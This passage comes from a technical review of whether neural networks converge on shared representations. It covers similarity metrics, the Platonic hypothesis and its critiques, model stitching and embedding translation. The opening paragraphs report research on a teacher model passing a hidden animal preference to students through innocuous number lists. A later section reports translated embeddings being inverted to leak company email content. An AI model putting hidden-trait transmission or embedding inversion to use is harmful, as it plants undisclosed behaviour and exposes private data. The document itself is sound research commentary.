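Some transfer occurred in every row, far more than chance would produce, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that a shared start is enough. But most of the effect disappears as soon as the models differ in any way. In Pythia, models with the same starting weights still have a clear advantage over unrelated ones. In OLMo, models that start from the same weights but train on different texts have no clear advantage. Transfer seems to depend more on the particular trained model than on the particular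 seed.

A simple preference for certain numbers may explain the small transfer between unrelated models, since both models could conceivably connect that preference with an animal. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer within a single model, though in OLMo they kept at most 36%.

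Preferences transfer much more easily between different models when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of just the numbers the teacher chose. Students trained this way acquired a preference for bears in 26 of 30 such pairings. But those probabilities include the ones for the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student probabilities, almost nothing transferred from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one, though a little still transferred between copies of the same model.

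## Whether the geometry of representations converges

Researchers can line up two networks of the same design unit by unit, but not networks of different designs. DINOv2-base, a widely used vision network, turns an image into a list of 768 numbers, while the language model OpenLLaMA-3B turns a text into a list of 3,200. Nobody can say which of the 3,200 should match the first of the 768. Even if the lists were the same length, trying to match individual numbers would be pointless because a layer can be rotated freely.

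The relations among inputs are easier to compare. Take n photographs, each with a caption, and let f be the vision network and g the language model. Each network yields a table of similarities:

K_ij = ⟨f(image i), f(image j)⟩,  L_ij = ⟨g(caption i), g(caption j)⟩

Both tables have n rows and n columns, however wide the layers are. If images 3 and 8 are similar in K, one can check whether captions 3 and 8 are similar in L. Comparing the tables requires knowing only which caption belongs to which image.

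The same method can compare two vision networks on the same photographs, which tests for agreement across architectures within one *modality*, or kind of input. Comparing images with captions tests for agreement across modalities, where the evidence is much weaker.

### Two scores, worked by hand

CKA measures how well the two tables correlate. One first centres each table, subtracting the mean of every row and column and adding back the overall mean, so that each row and column averages zero. With K̄ and L̄ for the centred tables,

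CKA = Σ K̄_ij L̄_ij / √(Σ K̄_ij² · Σ L̄_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs i, j. The score lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a whole layer by one number doesn't change it. Every pair of items counts, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest items. Let N_f(i) be the k items nearest to item i in the first network, and N_g(i) the k nearest in the second. Then

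score = (1/n) Σ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k.

Suppose six photographs show a cat, a dog, a horse, a car, a bus and a bicycle. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each network represent each photograph as a single number, so that the photographs lie along a line, and let k = 2.

| Item | Vision network | Language model | Two nearest, vision | Two nearest, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
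| Dog | 1 | 0 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 7 | dog, cat | bicycle, car | 0 of 2 |
| Car | 10 | 12 | bus, bicycle | bus, bicycle | 2 of 2 |
| Bus | 12 | 13 | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 2 of 2 |
| Bicycle | 15 | 9 | bus, car | horse, car | 1 of 2 |

The language model places the horse among the means of transport. The score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.75. This score depends on k. It would be 0.67 with k = 1, and with k = 5 it would be 1 for any two networks, because each item's list would contain all the others. When each item has one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.70 here.

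These scores are less impressive when compared with chance. If we assigned the captions to the photographs at random, the nearest-neighbour score would still average 2/5, or 0.4, and CKA would average 0.2.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different architectures, objectives and even modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only images and texts. Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence to the demands of many tasks, larger models and a bias towards simple solutions.

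Within one modality, Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from 78 vision networks, of which 17 were Vision Transformers and the rest were ResNets, including one with random weights. They ran every network on the same 1,000 photographs of places and computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores with k = 10. They also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each network's representation was good enough to solve. Networks that solved most of the tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few had more varied ones. This fits the idea that there are fewer ways to be good at vision than to be bad at it. However, 49 of the 78 networks were small ResNets trained on some four dozen different sets of images, some of them synthetic, so the weak networks may differ partly because of their training data rather than their lack of competence.

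The more surprising evidence comes from comparing vision networks with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to Vision Transformers trained in several ways, and the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored against the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision networks also scored higher against the language models. CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with captions, scored highest, as expected, but the trend also appeared in vision networks trained without text.

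The scores were low, reaching only 0.16 in this comparison. At that score, an image and its caption share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between networks of the same modality. They switched to nearest neighbours, arguing that CKA is too strict because it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The image-text trend also became clearer as they lowered k, the number of neighbours compared. They report the switch openly and give a good reason for it, which eases the suspicion that changing measures after a weak result would normally raise. But the switch narrows the claim, because two networks could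 share many neighbours and still differ in how they represent the overall layout of the world.

Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances that people perceive between colours. In a smaller test, Huh and colleagues reproduced this result, then mapped colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs. The map from photographs was roughly similar to the one from language models. Colour is a favourable case for convergence, since both words and pixels carry a good deal of information about it.

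Images and texts contain different information about most subjects, which Huh and colleagues admit limits the hypothesis. Their mathematical argument for a common endpoint strictly holds only if images and texts each preserve everything about the underlying events. For example, no caption conveys everything about a solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to show in a photograph. They suggest that the amount of information two modalities share limits how closely their representations can agree. In a preliminary test, longer captions raised the agreement scores.

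Even a perfect score would not by itself justify the word "reality". Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such scores can show that two models organise their inputs alike, but not what either model's internal states are about.

### Scores that rise by chance

Larger models usually have more layers, and wider ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that both differences tend to raise similarity scores even if the representations are unrelated. A trend towards agreement in larger models could therefore come from the way similarity is measured.

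The effect of width is easiest to see in another form of CKA. Let X be the table of activities in one network, with n rows for the items and d columns for the neurons, and Y the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's mean, CKA equals

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Up to a constant factor that cancels, the top of the fraction adds up the squared covariance of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y. Suppose the networks are unrelated and all neurons have variance 1. In a finite sample, two unrelated neurons still covary a little by accident, and the expected square of their covariance is 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the top comes to about d²/n. The bottom is only about d, because each of its two factors is about √d. The ratio is therefore about d/n.

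With 1,000 items and 100 neurons, then, two unrelated representations score about 0.1. The approximation breaks down when d is no longer small compared with n, and the score levels off towards 1. When there are far more neurons than items, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each item is similar only to itself and any two such tables look the same. The image-text comparisons covered values of d/n from 0.19 to 8.

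Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is just under 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Depth inflates the scores because researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try all pairs and report the best score. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs. The highest of 384 chance scores is likely to be well above their average, and the highest of 2,000 will usually be a little higher. Gröger and colleagues show that this gap between the highest score and the average grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. That growth is slow, but it adds to the effect of width, since deeper networks tend to be wider too. In their simulations with pure noise, the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

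Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including the search over layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the entire search.
3. Do this, say, 200 times, and find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

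If the raw score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. Repeating the whole search is important because the result was still inflated when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' original set-up. They then correlated each measure's scores with the language models' ranking by capability. The table gives these correlations before and after calibration.

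| Measure | What it compares | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Positions, after the best possible rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Calibration roughly halves the correlations for measures of global structure but does not change those for measures of neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items close together, and it showed no agreement after calibration. So the models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. A comparison of video networks with language models gave much the same pattern, although smaller video networks showed little gain however good the language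 model was.

They call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the original. Two models that agree about the whole layout must also agree about neighbourhoods, but they can agree about neighbourhoods without agreeing about the whole layout. The correlations measure whether agreement grows with capability, so a weak trend is compatible with a lot of agreement even among less capable models, and 0.45 is still a positive correlation. All these results compare images with text or video with text, so they don't count against the agreement among vision networks.

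### A denser set of neighbours

In the six-item example, the cat's neighbours were the dog and the horse in both networks, but the set had only three animals, so other neighbours were unlikely. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that a set of 1,024 images and captions has the same problem. It is so sparse that two models can pick the same neighbours because the set contains nothing closer.

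They kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the collection the models could draw neighbours from, first to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. As the collection grows, each model finds closer neighbours by its own measure of similarity. For a photograph of a car, the vision network may now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

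With DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. For k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both lower scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a tiny overlap shows partial agreement at best, even if it is very unlikely to occur by chance.

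Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same modality to check whether a larger collection lowers the score for any two models. As the collection grew to a million items, the smaller and larger OpenLLaMA models kept a score of about 0.6 with k = 1, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These are easy tests, since models from the same family share most of their training recipe. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, whose training differs a good deal, was also far more stable than that of any image-text pair. Across these tests the score within a modality at most halved, while the image-text score for k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

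The same-modality pairs have an advantage because both models receive the same input, whereas a caption leaves out much of its picture. To test whether this missing detail caused the drop, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write new descriptions of about 500 words each for the million images. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. Choosing new layers at each size, using stronger models or using models from other families didn't prevent the fall either.

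The agreement stayed about the same when k grew in proportion to the collection, from 10 neighbours out of 1,024 to 10,000 out of a million, or roughly the nearest 1% in each case. In the million-item collection, the trend with language-model quality disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000.

### Newer models and extra captions

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend has continued. They repeated the 1,024-item measurement with 55 language models, including recent ones, and compared the scores with the models' results on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The newer models do better on these tests, but their agreement with DINOv2 has levelled off. The line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models' agreement worse than guessing their average. Leaving out models with extra training after pretraining didn't change this.

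The old trend partly carries over to newer models on the kinds of measure that Huh and colleagues used, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the prediction of Wikipedia text. Koepke and colleagues give these measures less weight because recent models already score near the top of such tests. They also kept the vision networks fixed. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but newer and better vision networks might still raise the scores. Koepke and colleagues leave that experiment to others.

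Koepke and colleagues next questioned the matching of one caption to one image, since a picture has many valid descriptions and a short caption fits many pictures. They used one set with 11 generated captions for each real image and another with 12 generated images for each prompt. The score fell as they gradually added these extras, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match, and even with k at 1% of the collection. If an image has eleven captions in the collection, the closest neighbours of its own caption are likely to be the other ten, while the image's closest neighbours are other images, so the score drops without any change in the models. They rightly treat this as a fault in the measure, and a version with a fixed radius around each item stayed stable. This result therefore gives no reason to think that the representations themselves differ.

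### What the two modalities share

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, where every photograph has a category label, to find out which structure survives. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. Image-text agreement was 83–92% as high as agreement between vision networks when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA.

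CKA gives the most weight to the few directions in which a representation varies most, while RSA counts every pair of inputs equally. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the RSA between image and text was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored all directions. Restoring the weaker directions barely affected the agreement between two vision networks or between two language models, so those directions aren't just noise. Both modalities seem to have an orderly fine structure, but the structure differs between them. Longer captions improved agreement between image and text only up to 100 to 250 words.

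Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but arrange the details differently, though one of their own results suggests this is a little too simple. For the ordering of items *within* a category, image-text agreement reached 77–85% of the vision level, well above the figure for the ordering as a whole. A detailed description of one dog evidently contains some information about which other dogs look like it. The vision level is also a rather high bar, because the networks behind it were related. The highest RSA, about 0.95, came from networks of the same family, and the pair used to represent different families, at about 0.82, was DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3.

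This matters for the Aristotelian claim because the "local" agreement that survived calibration was measured over the nearest ten of 1,024 items, or about 1%. According to Koepke and colleagues, neighbourhoods of that size measure broad categories, so this agreement and the "global" agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. They accept the calibration and use it in their own work. Correcting for chance barely changes the low image-text scores in large collections, where the chance level is negligible.

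If the shared structure is coarse, however, CKA should detect it, since CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. It does with better captions. On the original 1,024 images, a calibrated version of CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the Gemini captions grew longer. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the terse Wikipedia captions had limited what Gröger and colleagues could find. The two results are compatible if images and text share a coarse layout and better language models don't improve the match much. If so, "local" is a misleading description of the agreement, which concerns the nearest 10,000 items in a collection of a million.

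Huh and colleagues allowed for much of this in 2024. They proposed that limited shared information would cap the agreement, but left open whether the cap would matter in practice. Koepke and colleagues answer that it does, because richer captions stop improving image-text agreement well before it reaches the level found within one modality. A defender could still say that even 500 words aren't equivalent to a photograph, and that the hypothesis concerns a limit nobody has reached. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a conjecture, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that measurements already show full convergence.

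The blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* suggests that these papers mostly disagree about which level of structure counts as "the same" rather than about the facts. This is true of the argument over neighbourhoods. But whether newer language models continue the trend and whether better vision networks would revive it are questions of fact.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

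In May 2026 three researchers at MIT proposed an explanation for whatever agreement there is. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, start from the idea that a network represents an object by adding up directions for its attributes. A photograph of a red car would be roughly the sum of a "red" direction, a "car" direction and a few more. In their model, the representation of an object X is

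f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a long list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every network. M lists how strongly a given network expresses each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies M and Z entry by entry. The columns of A are that network's directions for the attributes, and η is noise from limited training.

If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two objects depends mainly on how many attributes they share. Suppose each object has four attributes, each with strength ½. Two objects that share three attributes have a similarity of 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, while two that share none have a similarity of 0. If noise and overlap between the directions shift every similarity by up to 0.1, the close pair is still between 0.65 and 0.85 and the unrelated pair between −0.1 and 0.1, so every network will rank the close pair as more similar. But the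 order among unrelated pairs depends on the noise and overlap in each network. This would explain why networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on the overall layout, which Gröger and colleagues had left as the main open question.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the proposal by training sparse autoencoders on many models and comparing the resulting lists of active features. These lists often agreed better across modalities than the original representations did, as the proposal predicts. However, any processing that removes a network's peculiarities might have a similar effect. Subtracting the average representation and scaling all vectors to the same length also consistently improved agreement.

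Another test stayed within one modality by comparing representations of common English words. Across language models and text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search, the representations were more similar for frequent words than for rarer ones. The loss of similarity was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error of an average usually shrinks as the sample grows. Some of the difference between networks therefore probably comes from too little data, and more training should reduce it.

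Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation for the effect of width. They argue that trained representations are far from random, so calculations for random ones may not apply. They propose that wider layers have more room to keep attribute directions perpendicular, which makes the representations genuinely more alike. They found that the learned attribute directions do overlap less in wider models, though the raw representations don't. These points challenge the explanation more than the correction, which relies on shuffling the captions. Shuffling keeps the networks' real activities and breaks only the pairing, so it gives the right chance level whether or not the activities look random.

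The model accounts less well for the difference between a photograph and its caption. In the model, the list of attributes depends only on the object, but a language model can't represent a car's pose if the caption never mentions it. In a collection of 1,024 items this would rarely matter, because few items share even the main attributes. Among 15 million there will be thousands of red cars, and which one is nearest to a given red car will depend on the remaining attributes and on how strongly each network expresses them. If we extend the model to let captions omit attributes, image-text agreement should collapse in large collections, while two vision networks that receive the same pixels should keep much of their agreement.

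## Whether similar representations do the same work

Two networks can closely match in which inputs they represent as similar, yet use that information differently. A similarity score depends only on the activity in the two layers being compared, so it doesn't measure how later layers use that activity.

Suppose the hidden layer of network A holds (10b, s) and that of network B holds (10b, t), where b, s and t are the brightness, shape and texture of an object in a photograph. Let the three vary independently, each with variance 1. The first neurons of the two layers have a covariance of 100, and all other pairs have none, so

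CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999.

But if B's output depends only on texture, A's activity is useless to B, because it contains no information about texture. CKA can also be misleadingly low. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA, even though later layers can ignore them. A more direct test is to feed A's activity into B and see whether B still works.

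### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced this test in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They wanted to know whether the differences in weights between separately trained networks were genuine. They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs", and the method is now known as *model stitching*. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Train A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
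2. Cut both at some layer ℓ. Keep A's layers up to the cut (the sender) and B's layers after it (the receiver).
3. Put a small trainable layer s, the stitch, between them. It is usually linear. In a convolutional network it mixes the activities at each position of the image, in the same way everywhere.
4. Train only the stitch, on the task's training examples.
5. Measure the hybrid's error on new examples and subtract B's own error.

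The difference is the stitching penalty:

penalty = min_s L(B_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ A_{≤ℓ}) − L(B)

The stitch is necessary because plugging A straight into B would fail even if the two differed only in the order of their neurons. It also has to be weak, since a powerful stitch could learn the task by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the family of similarity scores that includes CKA. A high enough score therefore limits the loss, although 0.9999 isn't high enough in the brightness example.

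Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. Bansal and colleagues extended the method considerably. They contrasted an extreme "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations, with the opposite "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike.

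Their results favoured the second. They could join ResNets trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10 at any layer, with at most 3% more error. On ImageNet, joining a network trained on labelled photographs to one trained without labels added at most 5%. CKA was inconsistent in these comparisons, sometimes falling to zero for networks that differed only in their seed. Early layers from a network that was wider, or trained for longer or on more data, even improved a weaker network that received them.

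Bansal and colleagues tested the stitch by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, so the stitch wasn't simply learning the task itself. When they also trained all the receiver's layers, they could no longer reliably tell a trained sender from an untrained one with this test.

### Colours that pass for digits

*Model Stitching* (2023) found that stitches worked even from late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another, although late layers supposedly discard detail that early ones still contain. This raised doubts about what a successful stitch shows. Networks may preserve more detail than people thought, or the stitch may give the receiving network something unlike its usual input that still leads to the right answer.

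Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases where they knew what information each network had. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The receiver learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to rely on shape. The sender learned from patches of colour without digits. When they trained the stitch on images where each digit always had the same background colour, the hybrid scored higher than the receiver alone.

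Those images contained digits, so some information about shape might have leaked through the sender. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the stitch's training and test images too. They joined the colour network to a receiver trained on grey digits, and had the hybrid sort patches of colour into ten classes. The hybrid scored 100% at every cut, while the receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits. The method also worked when they replaced the sender with random noise, using ten random vectors, one per class, and 6,000 noisy copies of each.

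Their explanation is that a stitch needs little more than well-separated clusters. Linear algebra shows why. Let m₁, …, m₁₀ be the average activities for the ten classes in the sender, and suppose that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, as is almost certain for random vectors in a layer with hundreds of neurons. Then for any ten targets t₁, …, t₁₀ there is a matrix S with

S mᵢ = tᵢ for every i.

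The stitch S can map the red cluster to the region that the receiving network classifies as a 0, or just as easily to the region for a 7. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by cutting a digit network in two and stitching it back together with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network could still produce the shifted labels, particularly when the cut was late in the network. In their experiment with random vectors, accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap.

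The untrained sender in Bansal and colleagues' check fails because it doesn't separate the classes. The check shows that a stitch can't create clusters, but a stitch can still reassign existing ones. Stitching two good classifiers at a late cut is therefore almost certain to succeed, and success gives little information about whether they rely on the same cues.

Early cuts are more informative, at least on harder tasks. When Smith and colleagues fed clustered noise into an ImageNet classifier, it scored 100% at the last three cuts but under 5% at the first two. They also joined a network trained on ten ImageNet categories to one that classifies birdsong. The hybrid scored 88% at the last cut, above the birdsong network's own 78%, but only 15% at the first. Bansal and colleagues' networks could be joined at early cuts too, which is better evidence of common processing. It isn't conclusive,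 because a failed stitch doesn't prove that no good map exists, and Smith and colleagues note that longer training might have made some of the early stitches work.

Others have tried to make the test stricter. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's usual activity instead of to get the right answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary stitching's failure to account for what each network ignores, and reports that accounting for this reduces the problem substantially.

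### Translation without a dictionary

A test that requires matching individual items, not just classes, would also expose a map that merely reassigns clusters. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on text-embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They embedded a million short passages with one model and a different million with another, then trained a translator, vec2vec, on the two unpaired sets of vectors.

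For each model, the translator has an input adapter A, which converts that model's vectors to a shared format, and an output adapter B, which converts them back. A common network T sits in between. Translation from model 1 to model 2 is

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁,

and F₂ goes the other way. Training imposes several conditions at once:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them apart while the translator learns to defeat it. Another discriminator does the same for the shared format.
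- Converting a vector to the shared format and back should return the original.
- Translating there and back should also return the original, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
- The similarities among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

None of these conditions specifies which vectors belong together. They can produce correct matches only if both clouds of vectors have the same shape, and that shape is irregular enough for the clouds to line up in only one way. In one pair of models, dropping the third condition, the fourth, or the discriminator for the shared format reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

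Jha and colleagues tested translation between GTR, Granite and three models built on BERT, a text network. The translator had to produce a vector closer to the right target than to any other. The table gives the range across pairs of models with different *backbones*, the networks from which the embedding models were built.

| Test | Candidates | Correct target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| New passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
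| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages, to or from CLIP's text vectors | 8,192 | 0–72% |
| Passages, between GTE and the much larger Qwen | 1,024 | 88–92% |

Without translation, the score for models with different backbones on the new passages was zero. It was also zero with standard matching algorithms, even though these had the advantage of using both models' vectors for the same texts. The three BERT models are less interesting, because their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation.

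A translator could not pick the right text from 8,192 candidates thousands of times by luck, so these models must share quite detailed structure. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that agreement within one modality persists in large collections. Jha and colleagues limit their "strong" version of the Platonic hypothesis to networks with the same modality and the same objective, and all these models are meant to place texts of similar meaning close together.

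The translated vectors are also usable. With the best pairs of models, a tool that reconstructs text from vectors revealed some information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by GPT-4o. Jha and colleagues present their results as evidence of a universal representation, but the results on medical records are weaker. Depending on the models used, a disease from the patient's record appeared among the ten nearest disease descriptions for only 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when using a model's own vectors. The translator had learned from questions and Wikipedia text, and it evidently captured the shared shape only where it had seen many examples.

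Training also often failed. With related models, 14 of 15 seeds reached 80% accuracy in the allotted time, but with unrelated models only 3 of 15 did. The main results come from the best of several runs. One good translator is enough to show that the common shape exists, but the failures show that it is hard to find. Finding it also takes a lot of data. In one pair, accuracy was still 81% when the sample from one model was cut to 50,000 vectors, but it was 1% with 10,000. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later simplified the method by using linear transformations, the same kind of map as most stitches.

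### Moving a state into another language model

Even if two models' vectors match, one model may not be able to use the other's to generate text. In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit tested this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. He used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which process text from left to right, and FLAN-T5-base, whose encoder processes it in both directions.

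He first trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer state for a question into another model's. He tested it on 20 new questions, checking whether each converted state was closer to the target model's own state for that question than to its states for the other 19. This worked for 45–50% of questions in all three pairings of the left-to-right models. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 it worked for 5%, the chance rate.

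He then tested the converted states in the target model, which received only the prompt "Answer:". He replaced the model's activity after a middle layer, at the last position of the prompt, with the converted state for one question, and let the later layers run. The model wrote 25 tokens, and he checked which of the 20 questions had the internal representation most similar to that of the resulting text. As a control, he injected the state for a different question.

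| Sender and target | Correct question | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

The one success is modest, at 7 of 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for multiple tests. Each question had three trials, so those seven could come from as few as three questions. Phi-3 also rarely answered the injected question. When the question asked for the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only to have transferred an activity pattern with a measurable effect, and makes no claim about meaning.

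He concludes that transfer depends on architecture, but the evidence is thin. The clearest support is a single pairing with FLAN-T5. The injection results are weaker evidence, since all three models there read from left to right and both failures had Mistral as the target. None of the 180 runs gave Mistral its own state for a question, so the injection method may simply not work in Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit also lists size, instruction tuning, choice of layer and weight compression as possible causes. The evidence better supports his narrower conclusion that a good match between hidden states doesn't reliably predict whether a transferred state will affect the output.

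### Agreement on the problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied the same question in larger models, using similarity scores. They tested 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 smaller models solved them, then compared the models' activity at the last token of each problem.

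The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The same difference appeared in nearest-neighbour overlap, and in CKA after the two largest models were added. If convergence came from a correct picture of the world, one would expect higher similarity on the problems that more models solved. The difference was clear in science and misconceptions, but negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

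Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention over more of the text, which makes their activity more alike. Attention was more diffuse on these problems, but this is only a correlation. For mathematics, they suggest that few correct methods exist, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs an independent test.

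They also report that CKA fell from 0.875 in the layers before a model's "decision" to 0.274 in the layers after it. They place the decision at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will be right. They conclude that models share their processing of the input but not their reasoning. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Low CKA would also be weak evidence of different reasoning, since the score can fall without any change in what later layers use.

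In a more direct test, Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activity changed only 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness but don't use it. However, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so there was little shared information to remove. The information that predicts whether an answer will be right may also differ from the information that determines the answer.

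### When untrained networks agree more

Usama and Chang found that models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models had only 0.612. Of their results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. They conclude that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared architecture and data. Cárdenas Piepereit ran a similar comparison between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

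| Study | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang | Nearest neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Procrustes | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

CKA seems to be misleading in Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment. He attributes the trained models' low score to a few neurons with enormous activity, which dominate the measure. Chance may also have inflated the untrained models' score, because he used only 24 pairs of concepts and the layers have hundreds of neurons. Comparing nearest neighbours, which is less sensitive to both problems, shows three to six times as much agreement after training as before.

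That explanation doesn't fully account for Usama and Chang's result, because their untrained models also agreed more than the trained ones on nearest neighbours. The untrained models' overlap of 0.592 is far above chance for 800 problems, and probably comes from the wording of the problems. Random weights scramble an input but tend to leave similar inputs similar, so two problems with much the same words and format should stay close together in any untrained network. The higher agreement between untrained models therefore doesn't mean that the trained models learned nothing in common.

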